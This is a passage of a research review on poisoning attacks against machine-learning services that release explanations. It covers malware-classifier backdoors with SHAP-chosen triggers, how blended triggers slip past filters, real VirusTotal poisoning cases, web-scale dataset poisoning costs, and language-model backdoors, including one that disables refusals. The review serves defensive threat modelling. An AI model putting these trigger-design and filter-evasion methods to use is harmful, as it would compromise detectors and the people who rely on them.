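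These results are a good reason to assume that attackers will learn how a defence works, but they don't show that attackers will gain every other power. A cleverer method of designing files doesn't increase the number that the company accepts, and a successful laboratory attack doesn't show that anyone would pay to carry it out. But cost estimates go out of date, for instance when somebody releases a tool that automates a specialist's work, and the survey by Grosse and colleagues describes access in mid-2023.

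Gilmer and colleagues allow for this by asking researchers to consider future threats while giving more weight to real ones. They praise an earlier spam filter designed to catch the deliberate misspellings spammers were using at the time. The filter wasn't secure against every possible email, but its designers could update it when spammers changed tactics. The malware company can likewise tighten its query limits or screen submissions more strictly when attackers improve. But it can't take back explanations it has already released, so a mistake about future attackers does more harm in decisions about what to release.

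## Whether the attack needs the freedom that the worst case grants

If the backdoor worked only for someone with every power of the unrestricted attacker, the malware-detection company could stop it by denying any one of them, for example by hiding its model or rejecting files that no longer run. Severi and colleagues tested whether the backdoor needs all these powers by removing them, first one at a time and then in combination.

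They used EMBER's 600,000 labelled training files, half of them malware, each described by 2,351 features. They attacked LightGBM, which combines 100 decision trees, and EmberNN, a four-layer neural network. Before the attack, LightGBM classified 98.6% of new files correctly and EmberNN 99.1%.

| Attacker | Knowledge of the model | Training data they can see | Features they can alter |
|---|---|---|---|
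| Unrestricted | Complete | All | Any |
| Data-limited | Its type | 20% | Any |
| Transfer | None, so they train a surrogate | All | Any |
| Black-box | None, but they can query it | All | Any |
| Constrained | Complete | All | 17 |

All five attackers know which features the classifier uses, and none of them controls the labels. (The second limit may be too generous to defenders, since Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Under Siege*, describe ways to make antivirus engines label harmless files as malware.)

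### What the summed SHAP values reveal

During training, the classifier shifts its boundary to fit the poisoned files, but nearby clean files counteract the shift. The attacker therefore wants features that strongly influence the model's decisions, and values of those features that few clean files contradict.

Adding up a feature's SHAP values, as in the earlier example, shows which class it favours but can hide how much it matters. Suppose a feature scores +4, −4, +4 and −4 on four files. The values sum to 0, so the feature favours neither class overall, but their absolute values sum to 16, so it strongly affects individual verdicts. A feature that scores −1 on all four files has a sum of −4 and an absolute sum of 4. It matters less, but it consistently favours goodware.

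Severi and colleagues built two kinds of trigger from these sums. For a conspicuous trigger, the attacker picks each important feature and its value separately, and the combination soon matches no real file. For a blended trigger, the attacker picks only values that already occur together in real goodware. More clean data counteracts a blended trigger's effect on the decision boundary, but the trigger is harder to spot.

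### How the attack weakens as the attacker loses powers

Severi and colleagues tested the attack on malware samples that the clean classifier recognised. They added the trigger to these samples and measured the share that the poisoned classifier still recognised, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

With 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) and a conspicuous trigger of eight features, LightGBM correctly classified under 3% of the files carrying the trigger. With 1,500 poisoned files, it correctly classified 31%. Its accuracy on ordinary files hardly changed.

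The next table gives the LightGBM results at 1% poisoning. The triggers differ in size and type, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Attacker | Malware with the trigger that LightGBM still recognised |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted | Under 3% |
| Any features, 20% of the training data | About 4% |
| Any features, surrogate model | About 18% |
| 17 features, queries only | About 45% |
| 17 features, surrogate model | About 55% |
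| 17 features, surrogate model, 20% of the training data, blended trigger | About 89% |

Losing most of the training data changed the attack's effect by only about four points. Losing access to the model weakened the attack more, but recognition still fell by about 82 points, even though the surrogate was a neural network and the target was a set of decision trees. The weakest attacker, in the last row, reduced recognition by only about 11 points with 6,000 poisoned files and by about 40 points with 24,000.

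Attackers with all 17 features and direct access to the model did not clearly do better than those without access. Severi and colleagues describe the attacker who relies on queries as slightly weaker. But in the runs they used to test filters, LightGBM detected 56% to 59% of the malware when a conspicuous trigger was built with direct access, so random variation between runs may be as large as the advantage that access gives.

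EmberNN was harder to attack, and the attack's success depended more on the size of the trigger than on the number of poisoned files. Adding more poisoned files could even weaken the attack. With one conspicuous trigger of 16 features, EmberNN recognised 21% of the malware after 3,000 poisoned files, 37% after 6,000 and 54% after 12,000.

### Why only 17 features remain

The limit of 17 comes from constraints on how an attacker can edit a program. Most EMBER features are hashed, meaning that a one-way function has turned properties such as text strings into a fixed number of counts. An attacker can't easily edit a program to produce a chosen count, so Severi and colleagues dropped these features, leaving 35. Some of the 35 depend on each other. For example, adding a writable section also raises the total number of sections. After the researchers removed such conflicts, 17 remained.

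Severi and colleagues then altered 100 harmless programs and 100 pieces of malware and ran them in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing suspicious programs. The alteration often failed, usually because a program was already larger than the size the trigger required. Every successfully altered harmless program still looked harmless. Of the altered malware, 61% to 66% still behaved maliciously. The researchers estimate that an attacker could use up to 75% of the harmless files in circulation and 47% of the malware. An attacker who writes their own programs could do better by designing them around the trigger.

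The attack also worked on PDFs and Android apps. On a collection of 10,000 PDFs, with 1.5% of the training data poisoned, the classifier recognised an average of 21% of the malicious files that carried the trigger. Results varied a lot at lower poisoning rates, perhaps because the collection is small. For Android apps, the attacker could only add hardware and permission entries to an app's manifest (the file that lists what the app uses), and chose the trigger with a surrogate model. At 2% poisoning, the classifier recognised 43% of the malware.

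The limit on features weakens the attack considerably, but an attacker can partly make up for it by poisoning more files. Severi and colleagues report that the constrained attack on LightGBM at 2% poisoning was about as strong as the unrestricted attack at 1%. A recognition rate of 50% protects customers less than it seems to, because a malware author can test several versions and release one that passes.

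### Attackers who never use the service's explanations

The surrogate attacker would lose nothing if the company withheld its explanations or added noise to them. Nguyen and colleagues do not include such an attacker in their main tests of XRAND.

The query-only attacker in the table can also get around the protection by computing explanations itself. Severi and colleagues gave this attacker a SHAP tool that only needs to query the target on altered inputs, so the service doesn't have to return any explanation. The method takes a lot of computation and many queries, so a strict query limit might stop it. Such a limit would do little against a surrogate trained on the attacker's own files.

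The tests gave attackers generous access to data, so it is less certain how easily a real attacker could use a surrogate. The transfer attacker trained the surrogate on the company's own training files, and even the data-limited attacker had a fifth of them. In *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities*, Tian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used a separate set of EMBER files instead. When the attacker could alter 16 features, their attacks transferred poorly from a neural network to LightGBM, even with up to 6,000 poisoned files. Similarly, Severi and colleagues found that a surrogate did much worse when the attacker could alter only a few features.

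All these attackers are also assumed to know the feature set. EMBER's is public, but a company's may not be. Severi and colleagues list this assumption as a limitation, and Tian and colleagues suggest that an attacker who isn't sure of the features could plant several backdoors. A service that returns SHAP values may reveal the features, since a report that scores each feature usually has to name it. Noise in the scores wouldn't hide the names. Explanations might therefore help an attacker more by revealing which features exist than by ranking them, but neither study tested this.

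An attacker may not need SHAP values from any source. Tian and colleagues chose triggers by counting how often each value occurs and picking rare values of features that normally take very few values. They also chose carriers (the harmless files that receive the trigger) that were unlike typical goodware, so that the classifier had to rely on the trigger to label them correctly. When the attacker had full access to the data and the neural network, 30 poisoned files and a four-feature trigger reduced the share of malware that the classifier recognised to 0.2%. Under the same conditions, their versions of Severi and colleagues' triggers reduced it to between 49% and 60%. The gap shrank with larger triggers and more poisoned files, and the count-based triggers had no clear advantage against LightGBM.

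The choice of carriers may also explain why adding more poison sometimes made EmberNN more resistant to the backdoor. Tian and colleagues found that adding more typical goodware as carriers could weaken a backdoor, since the classifier can label those files correctly without learning the trigger. In *RAMP*, Xin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor using the scores a detector returns, without explanations. At 1% poisoning, however, it worked much better on one detector than on another.

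### Why the filters missed the blended trigger

Severi and colleagues tried three ways to remove poisoned files before training. They applied each one to only the 32 most important features, assuming the attacker would target those. HDBSCAN clusters the data to find tight groups of similar files. Spectral signatures finds the main direction in which files vary and removes the files furthest along it. Isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and flags files that end up alone after few splits.

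The table shows the results for LightGBM, with 6,000 poisoned files among about 300,000 other harmless ones. The conspicuous trigger left recognition at 56%.

| Filter | Conspicuous trigger: poisoned files removed | Conspicuous trigger: other harmless files removed | Blended trigger: poisoned files removed | Blended trigger: other harmless files removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDBSCAN | 3,372 | 93,430 | 1,607 | 115,282 |
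| Spectral signatures | 961 | 44,999 | 328 | 45,000 |
| Isolation forest | 6,000 | 11,480 | 204 | 8,927 |

Isolation forest removed every file with the conspicuous trigger, and recognition recovered to 99%. It also removed about 4% of the company's harmless training files, which may be acceptable. When Severi and colleagues ran it on all the features instead of the top 32, it caught only about 1% of the poisoned files.

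The blended trigger escaped detection because it used a combination of values that hundreds or thousands of real harmless programs can share, so the poisoned files sat in a crowded part of the data. Harmless programs are also very varied and form dense groups of their own, which makes a cluster of poisoned files hard to tell from a popular family of programs.

This stealth made the attack less effective. When the blended trigger used only the 17 features, LightGBM still detected 83% of the malware and EmberNN 85%, so this trigger was also the weakest in the filtering tests.

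A defender can also inspect the finished model instead of the files. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested a detector called MNTD on the blended trigger. MNTD trains thousands of small clean and backdoored models and learns to tell them apart by their outputs. Given one clean and one backdoored malware classifier, it would rank the backdoored one more suspicious about 92% of the time. But the poisoning rate was 4%, four times the rate in the filtering tests, and the defender knew which features an attacker could alter. Yang and colleagues then designed a backdoor for Android malware that protects only the attacker's own malware family, and MNTD did not reliably detect it.

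### A new test in 2026

In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) repeated Severi and colleagues' attack on LightGBM with the 2018 and 2024 versions of EMBER. Their attacker could alter 17 features in the older data and 19 in the newer, and poisoned 1% of the training files. They compared random carriers with harmless files that resemble malware. The table gives the share of malware that got past the classifier, so a higher figure here means a stronger attack. The last column gives the range over all four tests.

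| Trigger | 2018, random carriers | 2018, malware-like carriers | 2024, random carriers | 2024, malware-like carriers | Poisoned files that isolation forest found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous, rare values | 78% | 98% | 16% | 99% | 100% |
| Conspicuous, values with little influence | 70% | 99% | 15% | 99% | Almost 100% |
| Blended | 47% | 87% | 7% | 72% | 0–3% |
| New trigger, values that occur together | 29% | 79% | 11% | 99% | 1–10% |

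When the attacker poisoned randomly chosen harmless files, the attack was far weaker on the newer data, from 2024, than on the older data. The reason is unclear because the two sets differ in several ways, including that the 2024 set contained only 64-bit programs. Poisoning harmless files that resembled malware restored nearly all of the attack's strength. An attacker who can choose which harmless files to poison therefore gains more than any of these triggers could provide alone.

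Isolation forest again caught the conspicuous triggers and missed the blended one. But a stealthy attack was no longer much less effective. On the 2024 data, the new trigger let 99% of the malware through, while isolation forest found only about 10% of the poisoned files. A company that felt safe because the blended trigger was weak in the original study would have been too optimistic.

These tests provide little evidence about weak attackers. Utomo and colleagues let their attackers use the original training data and compute SHAP values on a clean classifier, so they limited only the features. They also edited lists of features rather than working programs, and didn't check whether any altered file would run.

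### Attacks that work without poisoning

Tian and colleagues also tested their reconstruction of the blended trigger on an unpoisoned neural network. It detected only 44% of malware with a four-feature blended trigger, and 19% with a 16-feature one. The features were already such strong signs of goodware that adding them was often enough to evade detection without poisoning. The conspicuous triggers had no such effect.

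Some of the blended trigger's success against EmberNN may therefore be ordinary evasion, which doesn't require touching the training data. Limits on submissions wouldn't prevent evasion, nor would the voting certificates described earlier, which guarantee only that poison hasn't changed a verdict. The effect depends on having plenty of features to alter, though. In Tian and colleagues' Android tests, it disappeared when the attacker had other data and could alter only a restricted set of features.

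*XSUB* (Vu, Lai and Nguyen, 2024) makes a more direct comparison on image classifiers. The attacker asks the service for an explanation of an image, finds the pixel that matters most to the prediction, and changes it using an important pixel from an image of another class. The number of queries per image stays constant. On CIFAR-10, this changed the classifier's answer about 80% of the time. When the attacker could also poison 10% of the training data with altered images, the success rate fell to about 76%, and accuracy on clean images dropped from 82% to 74%, which the owner would probably notice. Results on a second set of photographs were similar.

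In this case, the power to tamper made the attacker slightly worse off. The comparison somewhat understates the value of a backdoor, because the attacker changes a different pixel in each image, while a malware author wants one trigger to reuse on many files. The 80% figure also depends on a setting that multiplies the original pixel's value by 100 before subtracting it. An ordinary image file probably couldn't store the result. When Vu and colleagues swapped one pixel for another instead, the attack succeeded about 10% of the time. They don't compare this with the same change to a randomly chosen pixel, so it's also unclear how much the explanation helped.

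### Why other services may differ

Severi and colleagues think their method could work on other models that use lists of features, but they tested only malware classifiers. Programs suit this attack unusually well because they contain many fields that can change without affecting what the program does, and some of those fields can take thousands of values that almost never occur. Tian and colleagues attribute much of the danger to these rare values. When they merged rare values into common ones, poisoning 30 files no longer created a backdoor, and the neural network's accuracy on clean files remained about 99%.

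A lender's model might use only 20 features, most with familiar values, and the lender can check an applicant's income against payslips. The lender can also label a loan as good only after the borrower repays it, whereas a malware company learns within minutes that a submitted program is harmless. The attacker would therefore have to obtain and repay 1,000 loans to add 1,000 clean-label records to the lender's data.

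## Whether outsiders can get data into the training set

Unlike a lender, a malware-detection company takes in strangers' files every day. Whether the worst-case attacker that Nguyen and colleagues describe could exist therefore depends largely on how a service collects its data.

The attacker reads the service's explanations and also contributes some of its training data. Anyone with an account may be able to read explanations, but only some data collection methods let that person add to the training set.

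### Who can write to the training data

| Source of the training data | Who can add records | Can that person also read explanations? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's private records | Staff, or an intruder | Yes, but ordinary customers can't write |
| Files from sharing platforms | Anyone, often anonymously | Yes, with an account on the service |
| Users' queries and corrections | Any user | Yes, from the same account |
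| Federated training | Anyone with a participating device | They hold the model and can compute their own |
| Pages scraped from the web | Anyone who controls a page that the scraper visits | Only if the service returns any |

Outsiders can sometimes reach private data. MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, describes a 2020 case at Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. A misconfigured server let an outside researcher register for the company's private code repository, which contained keys to storage holding 70,000 video samples. But an intruder with that much access could probably take the model too, and would then have little use for the service's explanations.

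Companies that build malware detectors depend on files from strangers mostly because harmless software is so varied. Severi and colleagues point out that it comes in many versions, is built with different compilers, and includes programs that businesses write for themselves. A company can't cover all of this with its own vetted collection, so it buys labelled files from sharing platforms. The backdoor attacker wants to supply files of this kind.

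The attacker would upload files to a platform and query the company's service from a separate account. The company can't refuse files from people who read its explanations, because it doesn't know which uploaders they are. Some platforms now explain files as well. VirusTotal, a Google service that scans submitted files with many vendors' antivirus engines, already offered several AI analysis tools when it added one for code-editor extensions in June 2026, according to its *Crowdsourced AI += Knostic* (2026). But these tools are separate from the malware company's classifier, so an attacker who wanted the classifier's SHAP values would still have to query the company.

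A service that retrains on its users' input gives a single account both powers. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, launched on Twitter in March 2016, learned from its conversations. According to MITRE ATLAS, a coordinated group fed it abusive language, partly through a "repeat after me" function, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. The malware company would run a similar risk if it let users report wrong verdicts and trusted the reports. Attackers could then choose labels, which even Severi and colleagues' unrestricted attacker can't do.

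Retraining can also multiply what an attacker submits. *Rapid Poison* (2026) examines a system that generates synthetic variants of submitted examples and trains on them. Each submission becomes 3.3 records on average, so an attacker aiming for 1% of a 6,000-record training set needs only 18 submissions.

In federated training, each participant needs a copy of the shared model to train it, so adding noise to the explanations the service releases wouldn't hinder them.

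### Attacks through file-sharing platforms

The best-documented case comes from Microsoft. On 6 March 2013, somebody fed the company's automated systems hundreds of harmless files containing fragments of the patterns that antivirus products search for. The next day, Microsoft's antivirus software began to flag a Brother printer installer, an Epson program and a small utility as malicious. Jia and Batchelder (2013), writing from inside the company, reported in *Working together to defeat attacks against AV automation* that this affected hundreds of thousands of customers.

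*Immunity from antimalware automation attacks* (Batchelder and Jia, 2013) reports that the attacker sent about 300 files to VirusTotal through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Other vendors passed the files on and wrote detections for them. From late April, about 2,000 junk files arrived by the same route and almost caused another false alarm. Microsoft believed the attacker was probing for weaknesses in its automation and its detection patterns.

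This case shows that an anonymous outsider could get hundreds of files into a large company's pipeline and change its verdicts within a day. It also suggests that real attackers study a system's responses as well as submit data to it, although this one apparently studied how vendors reacted and had no SHAP values. The automated system wrote fixed detection patterns, so this wasn't a backdoor in a trained classifier. It also labeled harmless files as malware, whereas a malware author would want malware labeled as harmless.

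The case is also old, and a similar attack might fail today because Microsoft changed its system afterwards. The company began detecting crafted files automatically, stopped giving credit for other vendors' detections, and asked partners to state where their samples came from.

Two years later, Menn (2015), in *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*, reported for Reuters that two former Kaspersky Lab employees accused the company of attacks like these. They said its engineers had inserted bad code into common programs and sent the altered copies anonymously to VirusTotal, so that rivals' products would flag the genuine programs. Kaspersky strongly denied the accusation.

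The longer text of the report, in iTnews' *Kaspersky faked malware to harm rivals*, doesn't establish who was responsible. Both former employees were anonymous and declined to describe any specific attack in detail, and Reuters had no evidence linking Kaspersky to the printer case. But executives at Microsoft, AVG and Avast had all said that unknown parties tried to trick their products, and Kaspersky said somebody had done the same to it in November 2012. AVG's former technology chief described about four waves of bad samples a year for four years, which stopped after the company set up filters and improved its detection.

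In 2010, Kaspersky publicised an experiment that nobody disputes. The company created ten harmless files and told VirusTotal that it considered them malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 other companies had flagged them. The head of Dr.Web, a Russian competitor, told KrebsOnSecurity (2015) about a similar test. Dr.Web sent slightly modified clean files to a testing laboratory and said that they were clean. Seven antivirus products flagged them, and a week later half of the products did.

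These experiments weaken the assumption that poisoners can't influence labels. Using several antivirus engines is a good safeguard if each one judges a file independently, but if vendors copy each other, one engine's error can become the majority verdict. But here too, the errors were harmless files labelled as malware. Getting a malicious file labelled as goodware seems much harder, because the attacker would have to stop most of the engines from detecting it.

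MITRE ATLAS lists a later case, "VirusTotal Poisoning", which it dates to 2020. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. Somebody had used a code-rewriting tool to produce many variants of one sample and uploaded them in a short time. Several vendors classified the variants as ransomware even though most of the files wouldn't run.

According to the catalogue, the variants poisoned vendors' training data. The entry cites no references, and it doesn't identify a culprit or report a change in any model's accuracy. AVID's *VirusTotal Poisoning* (2023) repeats the account and credits the same McAfee team, so it isn't independent confirmation. The case is fair evidence that mass-produced files can get through the labelling process, but it only weakly supports the claim that they damaged a classifier.

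It also suggests that vendors may not check whether a file runs. If so, the harmless files in a backdoor attack could poison the training data even if they were broken. This would help the attacker only to a limited extent, because the malware that later carries the trigger still has to work.

Newer entries in the catalogue mostly don't involve poisoned training data. Five that MITRE added on 31 July 2026 are all researchers' demonstrations of attacks using hidden instructions to AI assistants or tampered model files. This may reflect researchers' interests more than what attackers do.

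### The price of poisoning the web

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates what it would cost an attacker to alter training data taken from the web. It assumes the attacker has little skill or money and no inside knowledge.

Many large image collections are published as lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses belong to domains that have since expired. An attacker can buy such a domain and serve any image they like to everyone who downloads the collection afterwards. The captions don't change, because they are part of the published list.

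In May and August 2022, the researchers checked which domains had expired. They calculated how much of each dataset an attacker could control by spending $1,000 on the best-value domains. The last two columns are minimums, and the image counts are calculated from the rounded percentages.

| Dataset | Images | On expired domains | Share that $1,000 buys | Images that $1,000 buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
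| FaceScrub | 0.1 million | 4.51% | 0.61% | 610 |
| CC-3M | 3.3 million | 1.04% | 0.08% | 2,640 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | 0.05% | 204,000 |
| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 million | 0.29% | 0.01% | 232,000 |

An attacker could buy at least 0.01% of any dataset in the study for less than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, that is about 41,000 images.

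An attacker gains nothing if everyone has already downloaded the data. To find out whether people were still downloading it, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged requests for a year. They counted a download only when one internet address requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains and made few unrelated requests. Even by this strict measure, people downloaded LAION-400M at least ten times a month and CC-3M at least 29 times.

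Wikipedia needs a different method, because editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. Its official snapshots go through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out to the minute when to edit each one, just before the snapshot reaches it. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an estimate from the same work that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text this way. That would be about 0.27% of DOLMA, a large public dataset for training language models.

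The attack is affordable at these prices, but that doesn't mean anyone has carried it out. In *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical*, the slides for a talk on the work, Carlini (2023) noted that there were some 6,000 papers on attacks against machine learning but almost no real attacks. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, still describes web-scale poisoning as "theoretically feasible and increasingly practical".

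### A fixed number or a percentage

For the same $1,000, an attacker gets about 380 times as many images in LAION-2B-en as in FaceScrub, but a share of FaceScrub about 60 times larger than their share of LAION-2B-en. Whether the bigger dataset is safer depends on whether an attack needs a certain percentage of the data or a certain number of records.

Souly and colleagues tested this by training 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They generally gave larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document had some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens (words or pieces of words). A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

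A hundred poisoned documents weren't enough, but 250 worked for every model size tested. Those 250 made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. The attack worked on the largest model even though it was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smaller one.

The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught a model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present, and increased the number of ordinary, unrelated examples from 1,000 to 100,000. The attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. However, each poisoned example was matched by a clean one in which a harmful request without the trigger was refused, so the number of these closely related clean examples grew with the poison. The experiment therefore shows that unrelated data doesn't dilute a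 backdoor, but leaves open whether adding more of the related clean examples would.

The attack was also fairly simple. Further training on clean text weakened a similar backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive realistic safety training. Even so, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, treats the importance of absolute numbers as a key finding about poisoning.

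For the malware company, the two rules lead to very different threat models. The 1% poisoning rate in the EMBER experiments means 6,000 of 600,000 files, but commercial classifiers train on tens or hundreds of millions of files.

| Training files | Poisoned files needed if the attack takes 1% | Share of the data if it takes 6,000 files |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 | 6,000 | 1% |
| 6 million | 60,000 | 0.1% |
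| 60 million | 600,000 | 0.01% |
| 600 million | 6 million | 0.001% |

If an attack's success depends on the attacker's share of the training data, the company can protect itself by collecting more clean data, and with 60 million files it needn't worry much about someone who can submit 6,000. If success depends on the number of files the attacker submits, extra clean data doesn't help and may even make things worse, because collecting from more places gives attackers more ways in. The company would then need to limit the total number of files each person can contribute, however small their share.

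The malware experiments described earlier don't settle which rule applies, because none of them kept the number of poisoned files fixed while adding clean ones. Tian and colleagues' backdoor with 30 files shows that a well-informed attacker can sometimes succeed with very few poisoned files, but it doesn't show that 30 would still work among 60 million.

Whether an attacker needs a fixed number of poisoned files or a fixed percentage of the training set may depend on the trigger. In the language-model tests, clean text presumably almost never contained the trigger, so adding more of it did little to counteract the backdoor. A conspicuous malware trigger made of rare values might behave similarly, though it would be easier to filter out. A stealthier, blended trigger uses combinations of values that also occur in real goodware, so a larger collection would contain more clean files that counteract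 it, and the attacker would probably need something closer to a fixed percentage.

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, offer a theory of the trade-off between the amount of poison and the trigger. They analyse a very small model in which the attacker poisons a fraction π of one class, shifts those records by a trigger of strength α, and changes their labels. For a model that can only draw a straight boundary, the trigger strength needed for a given success rate follows

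α ∝ π^(−1/2)

For a model that also learns a new feature from the data, as neural networks do, it follows

α ∝ π^(−1/4)

Suppose the company's clean data grows a hundredfold while the number of attacker's files stays the same, so that π falls by a factor of 100. The trigger must then be ten times as strong in the straight-boundary model, but only about 3.2 times as strong in the feature-learning model. The percentage still matters in this theory, but much less than a defender might expect. An attacker whose trigger is already stronger than necessary might not notice the difference, which would fit Souly and colleagues' results.

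The theory fits the malware service poorly because the attacker there can't change labels and must choose values that occur in real files. Neither formula describes the decision trees that LightGBM builds.

Researchers still often describe attackers by the percentage of training data they manipulate. In *Token by Token, Compromised*, Braun, Grebe and colleagues (2026) manipulated 1% of the training samples for a model that generates text and images, and so planted a backdoor in it. In a dataset the size of LAION-2B-en, 1% would be 23 million images, about a hundred times as many as an attacker could be certain of buying for $1,000.

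### Which services face such an attacker

One outsider could realistically both read explanations and add training data if a malware-detection service returns SHAP values and trains on files from public platforms. A determined attacker also seems able to submit several thousand files, since one campaign sent Microsoft about 2,000 in a few months, but it is much less certain that a modern pipeline would accept them all. At commercial scale, a 1% poisoning rate could require hundreds of thousands of files, so it looks more like a safety margin than a forecast of what attackers will do.

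For services that retrain on users' corrections, the assumption is realistic and may even be too weak, because the attacker can influence labels as well. Outsiders can also add data at low cost to services that train on scraped web pages, but explanations are largely irrelevant to that danger, because neither the attack described by Souly and colleagues nor buying an expired domain requires them.

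For a hospital or lender that trains only on its own records, the assumption that outsiders can tamper with the training data at will is only a safety margin. Most organisations seem closer to this case, as fewer than 5% of the practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey gave outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs.

A malware-detection company that isn't sure whether outsiders can get data into its training set could run its own version of the Kaspersky and Dr.Web experiments. It could send a few hundred harmless, secretly marked files through the public platforms and check how many reach its training set and what labels they get.

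## Whether tampering makes explanations leak more or mislead

An outsider whose files reach the training set could use them for purposes other than a backdoor, such as making the model reveal more about other people's records or changing the explanations that other users receive. Researchers have demonstrated both, mostly on images and small tables of personal data. The attacks differ greatly in how much of the training process the attacker must control.

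### Making one record stand out

*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) showed that an attacker who adds a few records to a model's training data can learn much more about the records other people supplied. The attacker has a target record, such as a photograph, and wants to know whether the model's owner trained on it. They add these records once, before training, and afterwards can only query the finished model.

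The attacker needs a dataset in which the owner's genuine copy of the target photograph makes a large difference to the model. Adding correctly labelled copies would work against this, because the model would then recognise the photograph confidently whether or not the owner had it.

For example, suppose a classifier labels each record by a majority vote of its three nearest neighbours in the training data. The attacker adds two exact copies of the target record, one with the correct label and one with a wrong label, and a slightly altered copy with the same wrong label. Querying the target once then reveals whether the owner has the genuine record. If so, the three nearest neighbours are that record and the two exact copies, and the correct label wins by two votes to one. If not, the altered copy is the third neighbour, and the wrong label wins.

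Neural networks don't respond so cleanly, so Tramèr and colleagues added 1 to 16 copies of the target, all with the same wrong label. The model learns to connect the image with that label, which makes the correctly labelled original, if present, an outlier with an unusually strong influence on the model. Before poisoning, models were 99.99% to 100% confident that one CIFAR-10 image showed a ship if they had trained on it, and 99.98% to 100% confident if they hadn't. With 16 mislabelled copies, confidence fell to between 0.4% and 28.5% for models trained on the original and to between 0% and 2.4% for the others, so any confidence above 2.4% indicated that the original was in the training data.

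They repeated this for 250 images, with models trained on about 25,000 images each. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an existing membership attack found 7% of members without poisoning and 59% with eight mislabelled copies per target. When the attack had to find half of the members, poisoning cut the false-positive rate from 24% to 0.05%. All copies of a target need the same wrong label, because giving each copy a different one made the attack worse than no poisoning when few false positives were allowed.

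Poisoning adds the most risk for people whose records were safest before. Among the 5% of images that were hardest to detect, four mislabelled copies raised the share of members found from 0.1% to 43%. Among the easiest 5%, the attack already found 73% of members, and poisoning changed little. A similar-looking image worked almost as well as an exact copy of the target.

A later attack, *Chameleon* (2023), uses adaptive poisoning to increase leakage from services that return only labels, though the attacker has to train surrogate models. In *Loss Landscape Poisoning*, Mamun, Doan and colleagues (2026) poisoned language models so that they leaked a record the attacker had never seen, with success rates of up to 100%. An attacker can also poison a model before it is trained on the private data. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites work in which tampering with a model's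 pretraining data made it leak more personal information after fine-tuning.

### Exposing a whole class

*Amplifying Membership Exposure via Data Poisoning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes an attacker who can target every record in a class. The attacker never sees the owner's data but has similar data of their own. In the simpler version of the attack, they mislabel their own pictures of, for example, aeroplanes. The model can no longer rely on the general look of an aeroplane, so it memorises details of individual pictures, which makes it easier to detect which pictures were used in training.

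With 1,000 poisoned images added to 10,000 clean ones, the attack's AUC for the aeroplane class rose from 0.69 to 0.93. (AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so 0.5 is guessing.)

The clean-label version leaves every label correct. It applies when the owner builds a classifier on top of a public feature extractor, a pretrained network that turns each image into a list of numbers. The attacker takes a correctly labelled picture of, for example, a dog and changes its pixels very slightly until the extractor gives it nearly the same numbers as an aeroplane. A person still sees a dog labelled "dog", but the classifier receives numbers close to an aeroplane's with the label "dog". Chen and colleagues report that their attacks substantially increased exposure with little loss of accuracy overall.

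A malware-detection company is a poor target for most of these attacks. It assigns its own labels, so an attacker can't add mislabelled copies unless the company also trusts users' corrections. The clean-label method needs a known feature extractor whose output changes sharply when the input changes slightly, and a classifier such as LightGBM, working on a fixed list of features, has no such extractor. A malware author who wanted to use the attack by Tramèr and colleagues to learn whether the company already has a sample would have to submit copies of the program or something very like it, which would give the company the sample.

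Organisations that pool their data are more exposed. Tramèr and colleagues simulated two parties each supplying half of a training set, one of which mislabelled its whole share. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the dishonest party identified 16% of the other's records, up from 9% without mislabelling. Two hospitals training a shared model could face this risk.

### The combination that nobody seems to have tested

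All these attacks read the model's ordinary outputs. As of late 2026, no published study seems to have combined poisoning with membership inference or model inversion based on explanations. None of the 25 attack studies that Oksuz and colleagues surveyed is described as tampering with training data. *Mitigating Explanation Leakage in Financial Fraud Detection Systems* (2026) describes a worst-case attacker who trains on the target's own SHAP values and is told which records are members, but even this attacker can't add records.

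One combined attack should work without any new method. Tramèr and colleagues' attack needs the model's confidence in a label. If a service returns only labels and SHAP values, the attacker could calculate that confidence from the SHAP values, as described earlier. Approximate SHAP values might make the result less accurate, which matters because the threshold in the ship example was a confidence of only 2.4%.

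It is less clear whether explanations would help an attacker who already has the scores. Shokri and colleagues found that explanations added nothing once the attacker could compute the model's loss. But Pawelczyk and colleagues report in *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Recourse* (2022) that attacks based on the distance to a counterfactual beat attacks based on the loss when the data had enough features. If that also holds for poisoned models, counterfactuals are the most promising kind of explanation to test.

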